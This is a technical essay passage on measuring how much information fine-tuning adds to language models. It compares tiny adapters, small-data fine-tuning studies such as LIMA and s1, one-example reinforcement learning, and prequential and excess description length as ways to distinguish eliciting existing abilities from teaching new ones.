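LoRA-XS trains fewer parameters than ordinary LoRA at the same rank because it reuses directions the model already has, but a task may need others. Baseten tried it on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had to look up insurance products and answer customers. LoRA-XS needed rank 1,024 to match ordinary LoRA at rank 64, and at that rank it had nearly as many trainable parameters as the ordinary LoRA.

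### Reinforcement learning compared with demonstrations

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on worked solutions. GRPO sampled several answers to each problem from the model, gave each a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not, and raised the probability of answers that scored above the group's average.

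| Trainable numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best with a million or more trainable parameters. Measured by the smallest adapter that reaches 90%, the complexity of "solve GSM8K problems" is far more than 120 parameters with supervised fine-tuning and at most 13 with the other training method, on the same model and test.

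It is harder to establish how much the 13 numbers installed, because Morris and colleagues give two starting scores for the same model. They give 76% in the text but 88.2% in a table of results from training on harder problems, where 76.0% is the score of the model with 3 billion weights. They took the 88.2% from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), where it is the score of the base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, not the Instruct version, which Alibaba had already fine-tuned. Alibaba reports 91.6% for the Instruct version in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

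| Starting score | Score with 13 numbers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 76% (text) | 91% | 15 points |
| 88.2% (table) | 91.8% | 3.6 points |
| 91.6% (Alibaba) | 91% to 91.8% | about zero |

If the model started at 76%, training 13 numbers removed more than half of its errors. If it started at 88.2%, training them removed about a third, as much as full fine-tuning, which reached 91.7% in the table. In that case, the model would pass the usual threshold of 90% of full performance, here 82.5%, before any fine-tuning, and the task's intrinsic dimension would be zero. Alibaba's score leaves the adapter almost nothing to add, although different prompts and scoring rules can easily change such scores by several points.

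Harder problems leave more room for improvement. In the table, the average score on six mathematics tests rises from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. However, these starting scores also come from the base model. On one of the tests, a 500-problem version of MATH, the 13-number adapter scored 74.6%, while Alibaba reports 75.5% on MATH for the Instruct model without further training. I put more weight on the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised training on GSM8K, which is 8 points at 13 numbers and 11 points at 120, because it does not depend on the starting score.

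### Larger models and different model families

Within the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trainable numbers to reach 95% of their fully fine-tuned score. Aghajanyan and colleagues had seen a similar trend across unrelated models, and comparing models within one family removes some of the differences in training method. But larger models also start closer to the threshold. Zeng and colleagues report that the base Qwen model with 32 billion weights scores 92.9% on GSM8K before training and 95.9% after, so it reaches 95% of its trained score with no adapter at all.

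Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trainable parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. A conditional measure should capture that difference, but a low count can then reflect earlier exposure to the test material as well as general mathematical ability.

These results all concern mathematics. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies TinyLoRA to a robot's control model, training from a handful to a few hundred numbers to change how high the robot carries an object.

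### Why rewards may need less room than demonstrations

Morris and colleagues explain the gap between the two training methods by counting bits. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the sampled answers itself, so only the rewards give it new information about the task. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most 1 bit, so k samples supply at most k useful bits per prompt. The exact figure is k × H(R), where H(R) is the entropy of the reward. If the model is right three-quarters of the time, each reward carries about 0.8 bits.

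A demonstration contains much more information than a reward, and most of it is irrelevant. A worked solution may run to hundreds of tokens, and the training loss gives the same weight to a crucial step as to an arbitrary choice of words. Supervised training therefore trains the model to reproduce the wording as well as the method, and a tiny adapter lacks the capacity for both. In reinforcement learning, features unrelated to correctness vary from sample to sample and their effects cancel out, while features that lead to correct answers are consistently rewarded.

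Thinking Machines Lab gives a more formal version of this argument. Each update in this kind of reinforcement learning is a direction multiplied by a single number, the advantage, which measures how much better the answer scored than expected. The direction depends only on the model and its sampled answer. The update's information about which answers earn rewards therefore comes only from the advantage and cannot exceed the advantage's entropy. This applies to policy-gradient methods such as GRPO. A method that also trains the model to predict its surroundings could learn more from each attempt.

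The bound easily explains why rank 1 is enough. Schulman and colleagues trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 samples each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits to an adapter with 3 million numbers. The bound does not explain why 13 numbers are enough. Morris and colleagues used 7,500 problems, four samples per problem and three passes through the data, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, over 400 times what 13 numbers can store at 16 bits each. Most of that information must have been redundant or unnecessary, as one would expect if the model could nearly do the task already.

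Tan and colleagues tested the argument by training the same rank-4 adapter with supervised training and with GRPO. On three-digit addition, both reached about 94% to 96% accuracy. The supervised adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and the GRPO adapter about 57. In a different task, they planted secrets, such as a random two-digit code belonging to a fictitious user. Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none, because the model almost never guessed a secret and so almost never received a reward for one.

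The addition result also shows a limit of the one-bit argument. When a model often samples the correct answer, each reward reinforces the whole answer, so the adapter can store details of particular examples. The bound restricts what the model can learn about answers it does not already produce.

The weak supervised results may also be due to the demonstrations, since GSM8K's worked solutions are not in the model's own style. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might go differently. A small adapter might do better with other demonstrations.

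### A rank-1 adapter for reasoning

One supervised experiment with a small adapter did much better, though the adapter contained far more than 13 numbers. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 long solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They compared a rank-1 adapter on every matrix with full fine-tuning on the same data.

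| Test | Before training | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% |

The adapter recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning. It has about 8.4 million trainable parameters, less than 0.03% of the model's weights. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold about 17 million bits. The training data contained roughly 10 million tokens, or about 10 million bits by Thinking Machines Lab's rule of thumb, so the good result is consistent with the capacity condition.

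A rank-1 adapter also makes it easier to study what training added, because each adapted matrix contributes a single number, a·x, at each token. With 64 layers of seven matrices, that makes 448 numbers per token. Ward and colleagues found that some of them respond to recognizable features, such as the word "Wait" or single-letter variables in mathematics. Switching off the MLP parts of the adapter made performance fall sharply, on one test to below the original model's, while switching off the attention parts did less damage. Attempts to steer the model by amplifying individual directions were inconclusive, so the evidence that any particular direction improves reasoning is weak. Rank-1 adapters are also enough to cause emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that can follow training on narrow harmful examples.

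### What such small adapters change

Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already has the knowledge needed for GSM8K and that training changes only its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea with an even simpler intervention in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. They used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer, which they added to the model's internal state at every token, whatever the input. Llama-3.1-8B required about 131,000 trainable numbers. Its GSM8K score rose from 1.1% to 70.4%, compared with 76.5% after full fine-tuning.

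Part of this gain probably comes from formatting. Sinii and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model put it in a particular notation. Zeng and colleagues, using their own prompt and scoring, measured 39.7% for the same untrained model. A measure based on the score doesn't separate solving the problem from writing the answer in a box, and the formatting may account for much of what the vectors installed.

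Reinforcement learning also changes little at the level of single tokens. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with four versions trained by reinforcement learning. Given the same preceding text, a base model and its trained version preferred different next tokens at only 1% to 4% of positions. The trained model's choice was almost always among the base model's five most likely tokens, and on average was about the second most likely. Most disagreements occurred where the base model was uncertain about the next token.

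Akgül and colleagues also replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. The accuracy then matched the trained model's exactly, as it had to, because the corrected text is the trained model's own. Their adapter experiment is more informative. They trained a rank-32 adapter on the attention matrices to imitate the reinforcement-learned model on only 100 problems. It matched that model's accuracy on two mathematics tests, with less than 0.5% as many trainable parameters as the model has weights.

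Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects among solutions the model already had rather than teaching it new abilities. Zeng and colleagues disagree. They gave the base and trained versions of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model up to 128 attempts at each competition problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained version stayed 13 to 30 points ahead, which they take as evidence that training improved the model's underlying reasoning.

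The two findings are compatible. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens depends on ten uncertain choices, and the base model gives the right token a probability of 1/4 each time. The model will get all ten right about once in a million attempts, so 128 attempts will almost certainly fail, even though each right token was among the most likely options. An adapter that raised each of those probabilities to 0.95 would succeed about 60% of the time. Whether this is a new ability or better selection is partly a matter of definition. But the change to each choice is small, and a small adapter may be able to make it if the same kind of correction works across many problems.

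## How many training examples a behavior takes

The size of an adapter and the amount of training data both limit what training can add to a model, but the amount of data is much easier to count. If fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples produces a new behavior, those examples can hardly have taught the model everything the behavior requires, so the model probably had most of it already. Researchers have made this argument about chat assistants and mathematical reasoning, and example counts also come up in work on emergent misalignment.

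### A chat assistant from 1,000 examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned the 65-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with good responses. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They used no reinforcement learning.

Crowd workers then compared the model's responses to 300 new prompts with those of five other systems. They judged its response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and tended to prefer its responses to those of a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. None of the five systems was the original LLaMA, so the study has no score for the model before fine-tuning.

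When Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training data, the share of the model's replies rated excellent in test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Six examples with formatting requirements were enough for the model to write structured documents, including a marketing plan, even though no training example was a marketing plan.

These results support the paper's "superficial alignment hypothesis", which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that "alignment teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". "Alignment" here means fine-tuning a model into an assistant. A pretrained model can continue a text as a forum quarrel, a manual or a patient explanation, and under this hypothesis fine-tuning selects the patient explanation.

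The hypothesis implies that a small dataset should be enough. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, and ChatGPT's ratings of its helpfulness stayed flat. More varied prompts raised the ratings.

### Reasoning from a few hundred solutions

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to mathematics, each fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long worked solutions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

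| Team | Examples | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 817 | AIME 2024 | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| Ye and colleagues | 817 | MATH500 | 79.4% | 94.8% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 | MATH500 | 84.0% | 92.6% |

The two teams started from the same model but reported starting AIME scores 10 points apart, or about three problems. Ward and colleagues' score for that model, 23.3%, lies in between. Different test procedures may explain part of the gap, since Ye and colleagues averaged 16 randomly sampled attempts per problem and Muennighoff and colleagues used a single attempt without random sampling.

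Ye and colleagues propose that the number of examples needed to bring out complex reasoning depends on how much relevant knowledge the model gained in pretraining and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge, not on how complex the reasoning is. To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. This model has the same architecture and size but was pretrained on less and poorer mathematical material. It scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500 after training, so the count of 817 is specific to the newer model.

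The count also leaves out the fine-tuning Alibaba had already done on the Instruct model, whereas Zhou and colleagues started from a model that had only been pretrained.

Ye and colleagues chose the examples from tens of millions of problems, keeping only those that strong reasoning models often got wrong. Training on 100,000 examples from a standard collection instead lowered the AIME score to 6.5%. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the effect of selection within a single pool of 59,000 problems. The model solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems after training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, 11 after training on 1,000 random ones, and 16 after training on the whole pool. With so few test problems, the one-problem gap between the chosen examples and the whole pool is well within chance.

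Only 53.6% of the 1,000 chosen solutions had the right answer, according to the researchers' automatic grader. Training on them still improved the model, which suggests that it learned mainly to reason at length and check its work. The model's AIME score also rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, without any new training examples, when the researchers stopped it from ending its reasoning and added the word "Wait".

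### Reinforcement learning from one example

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model with 1.5 billion weights, on a single geometry problem, and its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

Wang and colleagues tried 14 problems one at a time, and 12 of them raised the score by at least 28 points, so the result does not depend on finding one special problem. One of the other two had a wrong answer key and the other was too hard for the model, so the model almost never received a reward, but they still raised the score by 18 and 9 points.

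These gains without rewards make it unclear what the training installed. The untrained model put its final answer in the required box in only 60% of its MATH500 responses, and about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore compared several kinds of training, all on a single problem about finding the speed of the wind on a sail. One kind rewarded any answer that the scoring program could read, right or wrong. Another ran for 20 steps with no reward and only encouraged more varied output.

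| Training | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| More varied output, no reward | 63.4% |
| One problem, reward for a readable answer | 65.4% |
| 1,209 problems, reward for a readable answer | 65.0% |
| One problem, reward for the correct answer | 72.8% |
| 1,209 problems, reward for the correct answer | 73.6% |

Formatting alone can account for about four-fifths of the gain from the sail problem. The other 7 points are harder to explain this way, and Wang and colleagues take them as a sign that training also improved the model's reasoning. They conclude that the base model already had the ability, because a single example supplies almost no new knowledge.

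The gain is much smaller in a model without the formatting fault. Only about 2% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's responses ended in repetition. Training on the sail problem raised its score from 40.8% to 45.8%, and training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2%.

### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that a few examples do not exhaust what fine-tuning can teach. They trained Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. On every task, accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

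P = c × D^(1/b)

Solving for D gives the number of examples needed to reach a performance threshold δ, which is (δ/c)^b. If b were 5, raising the threshold from 50% to 60% would multiply the number of examples by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, and raising it to 80% would multiply it by more than 10. As with adapter rank, performance improves gradually, with no point at which the behavior is suddenly installed. The formula must eventually stop holding, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

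Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. In mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting errors mostly disappeared after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as more examples were added.

They then trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems, using the LIMA study's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24%. This weakens the LIMA study's evidence that more data stops helping, because its flat curve also came from a language model's ratings.

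Fine-tuning can also add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended. The base model correctly answered 8 of 100 questions about them, and after training on the events it answered 65. This gain is partly memorization, because the model had trained on those same questions. But its score also rose from 12 to 37 on harder questions that required combining the new fact with an older one. Facts like these are the clearest case of a behavior the model is not already close to having, and examples about one event, however many, do not teach it about another.

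Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that any claim that a few examples are enough must specify a target score. Doing a task nearly perfectly may take far more information than doing it well, so their restatement of the hypothesis includes that score as δ and measures program length instead of counting examples. This answers the objection that scores keep rising with more examples, since "1,000 examples are enough for 50%" remains true if 10,000 examples give 70%. But the drop in reasoning errors still contradicts the original claim that fine-tuning mostly teaches format.

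### Sample complexity

In learning theory, the sample complexity of a behavior is the smallest number of randomly drawn examples that gives a given training method, starting from a given model, a high probability (such as 95%) of reaching the threshold δ. The definition includes a probability because an unlucky draw may contain only uninformative examples.

Most of the counts above are not sample complexities, because the researchers chose the examples, and a count can leave out the data used to choose them. Wang and colleagues' final model needed one training problem. To help find it, they first trained the model on all 1,209 of their problems and ranked them by how much its success on each one varied.

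Which of two behaviors takes more training examples can depend on the threshold score. This table gives invented scores for declining requests for legal advice and for giving the right stock code for each of a company's 500 products.

| Training examples | Declines legal advice | Gives stock codes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 2% |
| 100 | 85% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 99% |

At a threshold of 80%, declining legal advice takes 100 examples and the stock codes take 1,000. At 95%, declining takes 10,000 and the codes still take 1,000. The pretrained model can already roughly recognize legal advice, so 100 examples are enough to reach 80%, but reaching 95% also requires handling many kinds of borderline request. The codes are all new to the model, but there are only 500 of them. Which behavior ranks as less complex therefore depends on the threshold.

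### Why an example is a poor unit

Even with a threshold, a count treats all examples as equal, although they differ in length, among other things. In the LIMA data, responses average 1,811 tokens for examples from wikiHow and 92 for those from the collection of language tasks. Like LIMA, Ward and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples, but theirs totaled about 10 million tokens, compared with about 750,000 for LIMA.

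Examples also differ in how many bits it takes to encode them using the model's predictions. A thousand predictable responses can contain less information than ten pages of unfamiliar codes, so some researchers compare datasets by their size in bits rather than their number of examples.

The number of examples needed also depends on which rules each example excludes. Suppose a model has to learn to pick one number from a list, and four rules are equally likely: pick the largest, the first, the last or the even number. If the list is 8, 3, 5 and the right answer is 8, only "the last" is excluded. If the list is 3, 9, 4, 7 and the right answer is 9, only "the largest" remains, because each rule would have picked a different number. That single example is enough to identify the rule, whereas a thousand lists that all begin with their largest number could not separate "the largest" from "the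 first". The CoinRun agents had the same problem, since moving right also led to the coin on every training level.

Finally, the number of examples does not show how often training uses each one. Wang and colleagues put 128 copies of their single problem in each batch and sampled eight answers per copy, or 1,024 attempts per training step. The run on the sail problem reached its best MATH500 score after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts. Training on one example did not reduce computation and may have increased it.

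The model made most of these attempts after it had learned its one training problem. By step 100 it was solving the problem almost every time, but its test scores kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training method kept pushing the model to vary its answers, while training on the single problem penalized variations that led to a wrong result. This is a conjecture, but it fits their finding that scores improved little after step 150 without the push for variety.

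The untrained model already gave the official answer to the sail problem, 12.8, in 6.3% of its attempts, so the answer contains only about 4 bits of information. An average LIMA example contains about 750 bits by Thinking Machines Lab's rule of thumb of 1 bit per token, but each counts as one example.

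## The codelength of fine-tuning data

The size of a dataset in bits is the length of the message needed to send its examples to someone who already has the pretrained model. Each example takes fewer bits to send as the recipient's copy of the model learns from the earlier ones, and the total is an estimate of how much the model absorbed.

### Sending the labels one at a time

Suppose Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have the same one. Both have the pretrained weights θ, the training script and the training inputs, such as a list of questions. Bob lacks only the labels, which are the answers the model should learn to give. Alice sends him the labels rather than the new weights, since a large model has billions of weights, and Bob trains the model himself.

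1. Alice encodes the first label using the pretrained model's probabilities.
2. Bob decodes the label with his identical copy of the model.
3. Both run the same training step on that example, so their copies stay identical.
4. They repeat this for the next label, using the updated model, until Bob has them all.

The total cost in bits is the prequential codelength:

codelength = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁)

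Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th input and label, θ₀ is the pretrained model, and θᵢ₋₁ is the model after training on the first i − 1 examples. If Alice made several more passes through the data, Bob can repeat them without receiving more bits, because he now has every label. They only need to agree on a random seed in advance, so that random choices in training come out the same.

The sum is also easy to compute because it is the total training loss during the first pass through the data, which training software normally records. Because Bob can recover the labels, the sum is an upper bound on their complexity given the model, the inputs and the training script.

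"Prequential" is short for "predictive sequential". The statistician Philip Dawid developed the approach in 1984, and it became a standard tool for the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen had introduced in 1978.

### Digits, word classes and the cost of learning

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applied the method to image classifiers that started from random weights. Sending the 60,000 training labels of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, takes 199 kilobits with a code that treats all ten digits as equally likely. Prequential coding reduced this to 4.10 kilobits, or about 0.07 bits per label, using a network that classified 99.5% of new digits correctly.

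Sending a trained network's weights and then the labels takes far more bits. At 32 bits each, the weights of a network with 98.4% accuracy take more than 8.6 million bits. Even the 290 numbers that Li and colleagues needed for a convolutional network on MNIST take 9.28 kilobits before Alice has sent any labels, and that network is only about 90% accurate.

Blier and Ollivier sent the labels in blocks and retrained between blocks, because retraining after every label would have been slow. Early blocks can take many bits to encode, since a large network trained on a few images may make confident mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their best network predicted new labels better than guessing after about 1,000 images, but its total codelength dropped below that of guessing only after about 5,000.

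Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used the method to study ELMo, a pretrained language model. They trained a small classifier to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's vectors for that word. They also ran a control task in which every word in the vocabulary has a randomly chosen tag. With vectors from ELMo's lowest layer, the classifier correctly predicted 93.7% of the real tags and 96.3% of the random ones, so judging by accuracy, ELMo would seem to encode the random tags better.

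The codelengths were 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 kilobits for the random ones. The classifier needed many examples to memorize a random tag for each word, while the real tags follow patterns that a few examples reveal. Voita and Titov tried ten classifier designs. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of them, while codelength ranked them correctly for all ten.

The same effect can give two models different codelengths even if they end up equally good. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, made images of three overlapping digits in red, green and blue, with the red digit as the label. After 100,000 examples, networks that received all three colors had nearly the same performance as networks that received only red. But the codelength for the red-only networks was about 300 nats (430 bits) shorter,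 because the other networks spent roughly the first 2,000 examples learning to ignore the extra digits.

### Subtracting what nobody could predict

The prequential codelength by itself is a poor measure of a behavior's complexity because it also depends on how many labels Alice sends. If the labels are partly random, each one adds bits no matter how well the model has learned the task, so the total grows without limit.

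Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, show that the number of labels can change which representation gives the shorter codelength. They trained classifiers to recognize digits from the internal representations of two networks, one trained on the digit images and the other on CIFAR-10 photographs. With 60 labels, the digit network gave the shorter codelength. With 31,936 labels, the photograph network's codelength was less than half the digit network's.

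They propose the surplus description length, which counts only the bits above what an ideal predictor would need. In principle, it adds up this surplus over an endless stream of labels:

SDL = Σ [expected cost of label i − cost under the ideal predictor]

The total stays finite if the model's loss approaches the ideal quickly enough. But the ideal loss is the true randomness of the labels, which is usually unknown, so Whitney and colleagues offer a second version that counts only the loss above a tolerance ε chosen by the researcher. On a plot of loss against the number of examples, the sample complexity is the point where the curve drops to ε, and this version of the surplus description length is the area between the curve and the line at ε before that point. If the data run out before the loss reaches ε, the method gives only a lower bound.

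Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace the unknown ideal with something a researcher can measure, the loss of the final trained model on fresh examples. For n training labels,

EDL = MDL − n · L_test

They use MDL (minimum description length) for the prequential codelength and L_test for the final model's average codelength per fresh label. They call the difference the excess description length and interpret it as the generalizable information that training moved from the data into the model.

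Suppose Alice sends four labels, and the model's predictions improve as she does so.

| Label | Probability the model gave it | Cost in bits | Cost above the final model's 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 7 | 3 |

The codelength is 7 bits. If the final model needs 1 bit per fresh label, four fresh labels would take 4 bits, so the excess description length is 3 bits. If the labels were coin flips, each would take 1 bit, and the codelength would be 4 bits. Four fresh flips would also take 4 bits, so the excess description length would be 0.

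The surplus description length of the first four labels depends on the loss of the best possible model, which isn't in the table. If that model needs half a bit per label, the surplus is 7 − 2 = 5 bits. If it needs a full bit, the surplus is 7 − 4 = 3 bits, the same as the excess. For a task such as writing out solutions to mathematics problems, nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, but the excess uses the final model's loss instead, which can be measured on held-out problems. The excess is never larger than the surplus, and the two are equal when training finds the best possible model. However, the excess only measures what the model learned in one training run, which may be less than it could have learned from the data.

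Dividing the excess by the number of labels gives the average codelength per label during the first pass minus the final codelength per label. In the example, this is 1.75 − 1 = 0.75 bits. The full improvement is larger, at 2 bits per label, because the first label took 3 bits to encode and a new one now takes 1. The sooner a model improves, the closer its average codelength is to its final one, so a model that improves after a handful of examples can improve greatly and still have a tiny excess description length.

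### When the excess can be negative

A measure of absorbed information should not be negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that the excess is at least zero on average if the training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution and no training step raises the expected loss on that distribution. The model has not yet trained on a label when Alice encodes it, so the label's expected codelength equals the current model's expected loss on fresh data. If that loss never rises during training, no training label takes fewer bits on average than a test label does under the final model.

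The third condition matters most, and real training can violate it. Donoway and colleagues mention learning rates so large that the model oscillates, training far past the best stopping point, and memorizing the training examples at the expense of performance on new ones. Even when all the conditions hold, a single measurement can be slightly negative by chance.

Blier and Ollivier, and later Voita and Titov, had already subtracted the final model's loss from the prequential codelength, but they measured that loss on the training labels. If a model memorizes the four coin flips perfectly, its loss on them is zero, so the earlier calculation gives 4 bits. The excess description length is zero, because memorizing those flips doesn't help the model predict new ones.

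Tan and colleagues measured adapter capacity in memorized bits. Their adapters saved less than 0.25 bits per sequence on random sequences outside the training data. An adapter can therefore be filled to capacity and still have an excess description length of zero.

### What the toy models show

Donoway and colleagues work through several idealized cases to explain how their measure behaves, starting with random labels. With ten equally likely labels, each label takes 3.3 bits to encode both before and after training, so the excess is zero however long training lasts. If researchers shuffle the labels and still measure a large excess, something is therefore wrong with the experiment.

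The result assumes that the final model's predictions for new labels remain suitably uncertain. A model that has memorized coin flips might predict new flips with 90% confidence. It would be wrong half the time, and its average codelength would be about 1.7 bits per flip. The excess for four training flips would be about 4 − 7 = −3 bits, which indicates that training has made the model's predictions worse.

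The second case is **one example that settles a rule**. In the earlier example of four equally likely rules for picking a number from a list, the answer 9 for the list 3, 9, 4, 7 has probability 1/4 and takes 2 bits to encode. That answer identifies the rule, so the model can then predict every later answer with certainty, and those answers take 0 bits. The excess description length is only 2 bits, but those 2 bits improve the prediction of every later answer.

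Donoway and colleagues add that a single yes-or-no label can provide more than one bit. This is true of some labels. Suppose there are eight equally likely rules, and only one gives "yes" for a certain question. A "yes" has probability 1/8, so it provides 3 bits and identifies the rule. A "no" provides only about 0.2 bits and leaves seven rules. On average, the label provides about 0.54 bits. Donoway and colleagues overstate the point when they write that the mutual information between a label and the rule can be large even if the label's entropy is small. Mutual information is an average, and it can't exceed the entropy of either variable.

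Like a count of examples, the codelength doesn't include the work of selecting them. Bob already has the questions, so if Alice searched through a million of them for the one that distinguishes the rules, her search added information to the dataset that the codelength doesn't count.

The third case is **structure on rare inputs**. If a rule saves 5 bits on 1% of inputs, learning it lowers the average codelength by only 0.05 bits per example. A behavior that appears only on unusual requests has little effect on an average over ordinary requests, even if it matters a great deal when it appears. A researcher who cares about the rare requests has to draw the test examples from those requests.

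The last two cases are tasks with many parts and tasks that require a particular answer format. The table below illustrates them with invented numbers, giving the excess description length per training example.

| Training examples | Choose one of 8 familiar styles | Learn 100 new words | Learn 100 new words and a format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 1.44 | 1.84 |
| 180 | 0.02 | 2.39 | 2.50 |
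| 500 | 0.006 | 1.54 | 1.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

In the second column, the model can already write in all eight styles. The first example takes 3 bits because it shows which style to use. Later examples add no bits, so the average falls from the start.

In the third column, each new word has one of 256 possible meanings, so the model has to absorb 8 bits for each, or 800 in all. Each example covers one word chosen at random. After ten examples the model has learned about ten words, which seldom come up in the test, so it has absorbed very little that helps with fresh examples. The average absorbed per example rises as the model learns more words, and Donoway and colleagues' formula puts the peak at about 1.8 examples per word. After that, most examples repeat words the model has already learned, and the average falls.

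The fourth column adds a fixed 20-bit answer format, which the model learns fully within ten examples. The average starts high because of the format, dips as the format bits are spread over more examples, and rises again as the model learns the words. To avoid confusing learning the format with learning the words, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer part of the output or teaching the format beforehand. This would matter for results such as those of Wang and colleagues, where much of the gain may have come from formatting.

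### Elicitation and teaching

Fine-tuning can elicit an ability that the pretrained model already had but did not show by default, or teach one that it lacked. The two cases can look identical before fine-tuning because both produce low scores. Donoway and colleagues think the difference matters for safety, because people with limited data and computing power may be able to elicit a hidden ability, while teaching a missing one takes more information.

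They propose to tell elicitation from teaching by how the excess description length changes with dataset size. In elicitation (the second column of the table), the excess per example falls from the beginning, and the total is small compared with the improvement. In teaching (the third column), the excess per example rises for a while before it falls, and the total is large.

Donoway and colleagues preview the experiments in a companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026). These covered Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights, and TinyStories-1B, on tasks such as arithmetic and reasoning. As the dataset grew, the excess per token fell steadily in elicitation but first rose in teaching. When the experimenters shuffled the labels, the excess fell to nearly zero. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable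 performance, and that in many cases a few bits from a single example recovered a large share of a model's best achievable score.

In the most persuasive experiment, researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured a task that had shown the teaching pattern without this preparation. The task now showed the elicitation pattern and needed 10 to 100 times less information. Because the researchers changed the model's prior knowledge directly, this is good evidence that prior knowledge can cause the elicitation pattern.

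The reverse inference, from a falling curve to elicitation, is weaker. Suppose a developer trains a model to end every reply with a new password of 8 random bits. The password takes 8 bits to encode in the first example and none in the rest, so the excess per example falls from the start, as it does in elicitation. But the pretrained model cannot have contained the password. A falling curve shows that the model needed little information and got it early, which is usually the case for a latent ability but is also true of a short new fact.

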